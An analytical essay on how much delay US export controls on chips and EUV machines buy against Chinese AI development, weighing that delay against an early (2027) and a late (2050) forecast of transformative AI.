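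The Office of Technology Assessment warned against treating even weapons of mass destruction as one category. It thought controls had their best chance against nuclear weapons, because bomb material is difficult and costly to make. It expected them to be a weak barrier to biological weapons, because food and drug companies everywhere use the same equipment. Some parts of AI resemble the nuclear case and others the biological one. EUV machines are harder to get than anything on the nuclear lists, while algorithms and published models spread even more easily than biotechnology.

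### What a year is worth

The Office of Technology Assessment said that export controls give other measures time to work. It thought the delay was "probably impossible to quantify", but gave examples of why it could matter. Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait if it had been able to buy freely. Being denied foreign technology probably slowed Argentina and Brazil until they were ready to join the non-proliferation system.

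In each example the time was valuable because of something that happened during it. If no other measure is under way, a year of delay is worth less, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that a government has some fixed chance each year of giving up its programme:

Chance of giving up during the delay = 1 − (1 − yearly chance) ^ years of delay

If a government has a 5% chance each year of giving up its nuclear programme, a two-year delay gives about a 10% chance that it will give up before it has the bomb. If diplomacy raises the yearly chance to 20%, the same delay gives a 36% chance, even though the export controls are identical. Washington was doing little to raise the chance in Pakistan when that country's programme was delayed, while foreign governments used the delay in Iran to negotiate the 2015 agreement.

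In the nuclear case, it was realistic to hope that a country would give up its pursuit of the bomb. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only nine states have nuclear weapons because the vast majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against them. China is very unlikely to give up AI, because its companies want it for ordinary business, apart from any military use. Delaying Chinese AI therefore has to be useful for some other reason.

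One possible use of the lead is to make AI safer. If American developers are eight months ahead, they could spend up to eight months on safety work without a Chinese company overtaking them. Only the part of that time that results from the controls counts as a benefit of the controls. The lead would not improve safety if American developers used it to develop AI faster. Other uses that Horowitz and Kahn mention are investing to extend the lead and winning a larger share of the market.

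The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the benefits of export controls are long-term and spread over a whole country, while a few companies pay the costs at once. In 1992 the US government refused licences worth about 0.1% of all American exports, counting controls of every kind. That was a small cost for the economy but not for the companies concerned.

### Two forecasts of AI

How much a year's delay to Chinese AI matters depends largely on when AI becomes capable enough to change the balance of power. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

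Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. They calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its milestone is a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050,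 with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, is 2047.

Differences between the milestones explain part of the disagreement, but not a gap of more than twenty years. Replacing AI researchers is narrower than outperforming professionals in every office job, and a majority of a panel may take years to agree that a milestone has been reached. Yet Lifland and colleagues think AI that beats top experts at virtually everything may well exist before 2028, even though it sounds harder to build than the institute's system.

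The institute's survey closed in May, before METR's estimate. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Expert opinion may therefore have moved since. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but it also describes many sceptics.

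A date well before 2050 seems more likely than not. The case for 2027 is weaker, because it relies heavily on one recent estimate for one company.

### Eight months in 2027 and in 2050

This comparison uses a delay of eight months, the longest that the evidence supports for Chinese models, and assumes that China would otherwise have reached each milestone at the same time as the United States. One of Lifland and colleagues' simpler calculations gives September 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. The table compares that date with the institute's median and assumes that China begins large-scale use of its own EUV machines in 2038.

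| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| American date for the milestone | September 2027 | 2050 |
| Time left to prepare, from December 2026 | 9 months | About 23 years |
| Chinese EUV machines | 11 years after the milestone | 12 years before it |
| Chinese date for the milestone | May 2028 | Probably 2050 |
| Delay that remains | 8 months | Probably none |

On the early forecast, the eight-month lead would come at the most important time. With progress running at 1.7 times the old pace, it would equal about 14 months of progress at the old pace, and more if AI researchers sped up the work further. Governments would have only nine months to decide how to use the lead. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The lead would make a pause less risky for American companies, but only if the terms were ready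 in time.

Theft could remove most of that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the model's weights. The controls would still limit how many AI researchers China could run, because each one needs chips to run. With a fifth of America's compute, roughly the ratio in 2025, China could run about a fifth as many.

If the late forecast is right, today's delay will probably be gone before the milestone arrives. By then China would have been using its own EUV machines for twelve years, long enough to make up much of its chip shortage. The controls would have delayed a series of earlier Chinese models, which may have some value, but they would not have changed who reached the milestone first.

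Even on the estimates of the institute's experts, there is roughly a 20% chance that AI reaches this level by 2039, about the time China has its own EUV machines. This figure multiplies an 80% chance that AI reaches the level this century by a 25% chance that, if it does, it does so by 2039.

The danger that controls speed up Chinese toolmaking also depends on the date of the milestone. If controls brought China's EUV machines forward from 2043 to 2038, that would make no difference to a milestone in 2027, when China would have no such machines either way, and little difference to one in 2050, when it would have them either way. But if the milestone came in 2040, China would already have had its own machines for two years, rather than still being three years away from having them.
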